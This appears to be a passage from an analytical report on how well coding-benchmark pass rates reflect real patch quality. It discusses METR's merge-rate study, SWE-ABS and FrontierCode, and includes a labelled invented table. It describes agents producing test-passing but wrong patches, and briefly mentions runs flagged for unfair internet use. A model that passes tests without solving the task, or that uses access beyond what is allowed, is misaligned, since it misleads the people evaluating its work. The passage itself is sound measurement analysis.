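METR found that the gap between test scores and adjusted merge rates widened by 9.6 points a year. A gap in points, like score inflation, grows with the pass rate even if the share of passing patches that are unacceptable stays the same. Between the oldest and newest models in METR's sample, the pass rate rose from 32% to 66%. If maintainers had always rejected half of the passing patches, the gap would have widened from 16 points to 33.

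The same reasoning gives a baseline for METR's trend. A straight line fitted to the five models' pass rates by release date rises about 28 points a year. If the refused share had stayed at its average, the gap would have widened each year by 28 points multiplied by that share. The next table compares this with what METR observed.

| Measure | Average gap | Widening per year at a constant share | Observed widening per year (standard error) |
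|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, adjusted | 24.2 points | 12 points | 9.6 points (5.5) |
| Merged, unadjusted | 34.9 points | 18 points | 15.5 points (4.6) |
| At least 80% of the way to a mergeable patch, unadjusted | 23.8 points | 12 points | 12.3 points (4.0) |
| Merged, adjusted, leading models only | 20.6 points | 11 points | 4.1 points (12.1) |

The third row uses the maintainers' ratings of how much progress each patch made, a looser standard than a decision to merge. The last row leaves out GPT-5, which was not the top model on SWE-bench Verified when it came out.

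In every row, the observed widening is close to or below what a constant share would produce, so there is no sign that the refused share rose. The standard errors are too large, especially in the last row, to tell whether it fell. METR treats the trend as weak evidence. It held for Sphinx and pytest, but the gap appeared to narrow for scikit-learn.

A blog post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, draws the bleaker conclusion from the same data that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It fits three curves to the five merge rates and tests how well each predicts the merge rate of a model left out of the fit. A flat line had the smallest error (0.0100), followed by a single step up in late 2024 (0.0117) and a steady rise (0.0129).

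If merge rates had been flat across all five models while pass rates doubled, the share of passing patches that were refused would have climbed from about a third to about two-thirds. But five points are too few for this test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the other four, so when the test leaves it out, the rising line has to be extrapolated far beyond the remaining models. The flat line also scored better despite the large increase in merged patches that METR reports between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the test could easily miss a smaller increase.

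### Harder tasks in the mix

As CT-Repair's results on Defects4J suggested, the overall share of a stronger agent's passing patches that are wrong can rise simply because it passes harder tasks, which may have weaker tests or subtler errors. In this invented benchmark, 10% of passing patches are wrong on easy tasks and 30% on hard tasks, whichever agent wrote them.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
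|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks passed | 40 | 50 |
| Of these, wrong | 4 | 5 |
| Hard tasks passed | 10 | 40 |
| Of these, wrong | 3 | 12 |
| Overall overfitting share | 14% | 19% |

The strong agent is just as reliable on each kind of task, but its overall share of overfitting patches is five points higher. To remove this effect, an auditor could compare two agents only on tasks that both passed, or report the share separately for each level of difficulty.

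SWE-ABS offers some indirect evidence that a larger share of passing patches is wrong on harder tasks. Its new tests lowered the average score of 13 agents by 16.5 points on a sample of SWE-bench Pro tasks. For the share of passing patches rejected to be no higher than the 19.8% on Verified, the agents would have had to pass an average of at least 83% of the sample under the original tests. This seems unlikely, since the best agent passed only 45.9% of the full benchmark, although the sample excluded tasks that every agent had failed.

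Verified uses only Python, which complicates the comparison with Pro. But the new tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 75% of the Python tasks in the Pro sample, compared with 50% of all Verified tasks, even though the Pro audit had fewer agents whose patches could fail.

If harder tasks do have a larger share of wrong patches, the overall figures understate how much stronger agents have improved. In the bash-only groups, stronger agents could then be overfitting less on tasks of equal difficulty, even though the overall shares are 25–28%.

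METR's earlier review used much larger tasks, but it doesn't isolate this effect. The human patches averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, plus or minus 19 points (METR, 2025). The reviewers also marked patches down for missing tests, documentation and formatting, so their verdicts combine overfitting with other faults.

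### Patches from 2026 models

The newest model in METR's maintainer study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and the SWE-ABS results stop at the end of that year. Some later models have been tested on FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects, along with the criteria a patch must meet before they would merge it.

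A patch that fails any of the criteria marked as blockers scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many of the other criteria it meets. Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. A revised version also gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

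Blockers can concern style as well as behaviour, so these low scores are not evidence of a high overfitting share. One task was to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest directly to the error stream. The output was exactly what the task required, but the patch failed a blocker because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest.

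Lu and colleagues check behaviour, damage to existing code and code quality separately, so one could calculate an overfitting share from the same data by counting the patches that pass a project's ordinary tests but fail one of the stricter behavioural checks. But the published scores combine all the criteria, and Cognition has kept the tasks private to prevent models from training on them.
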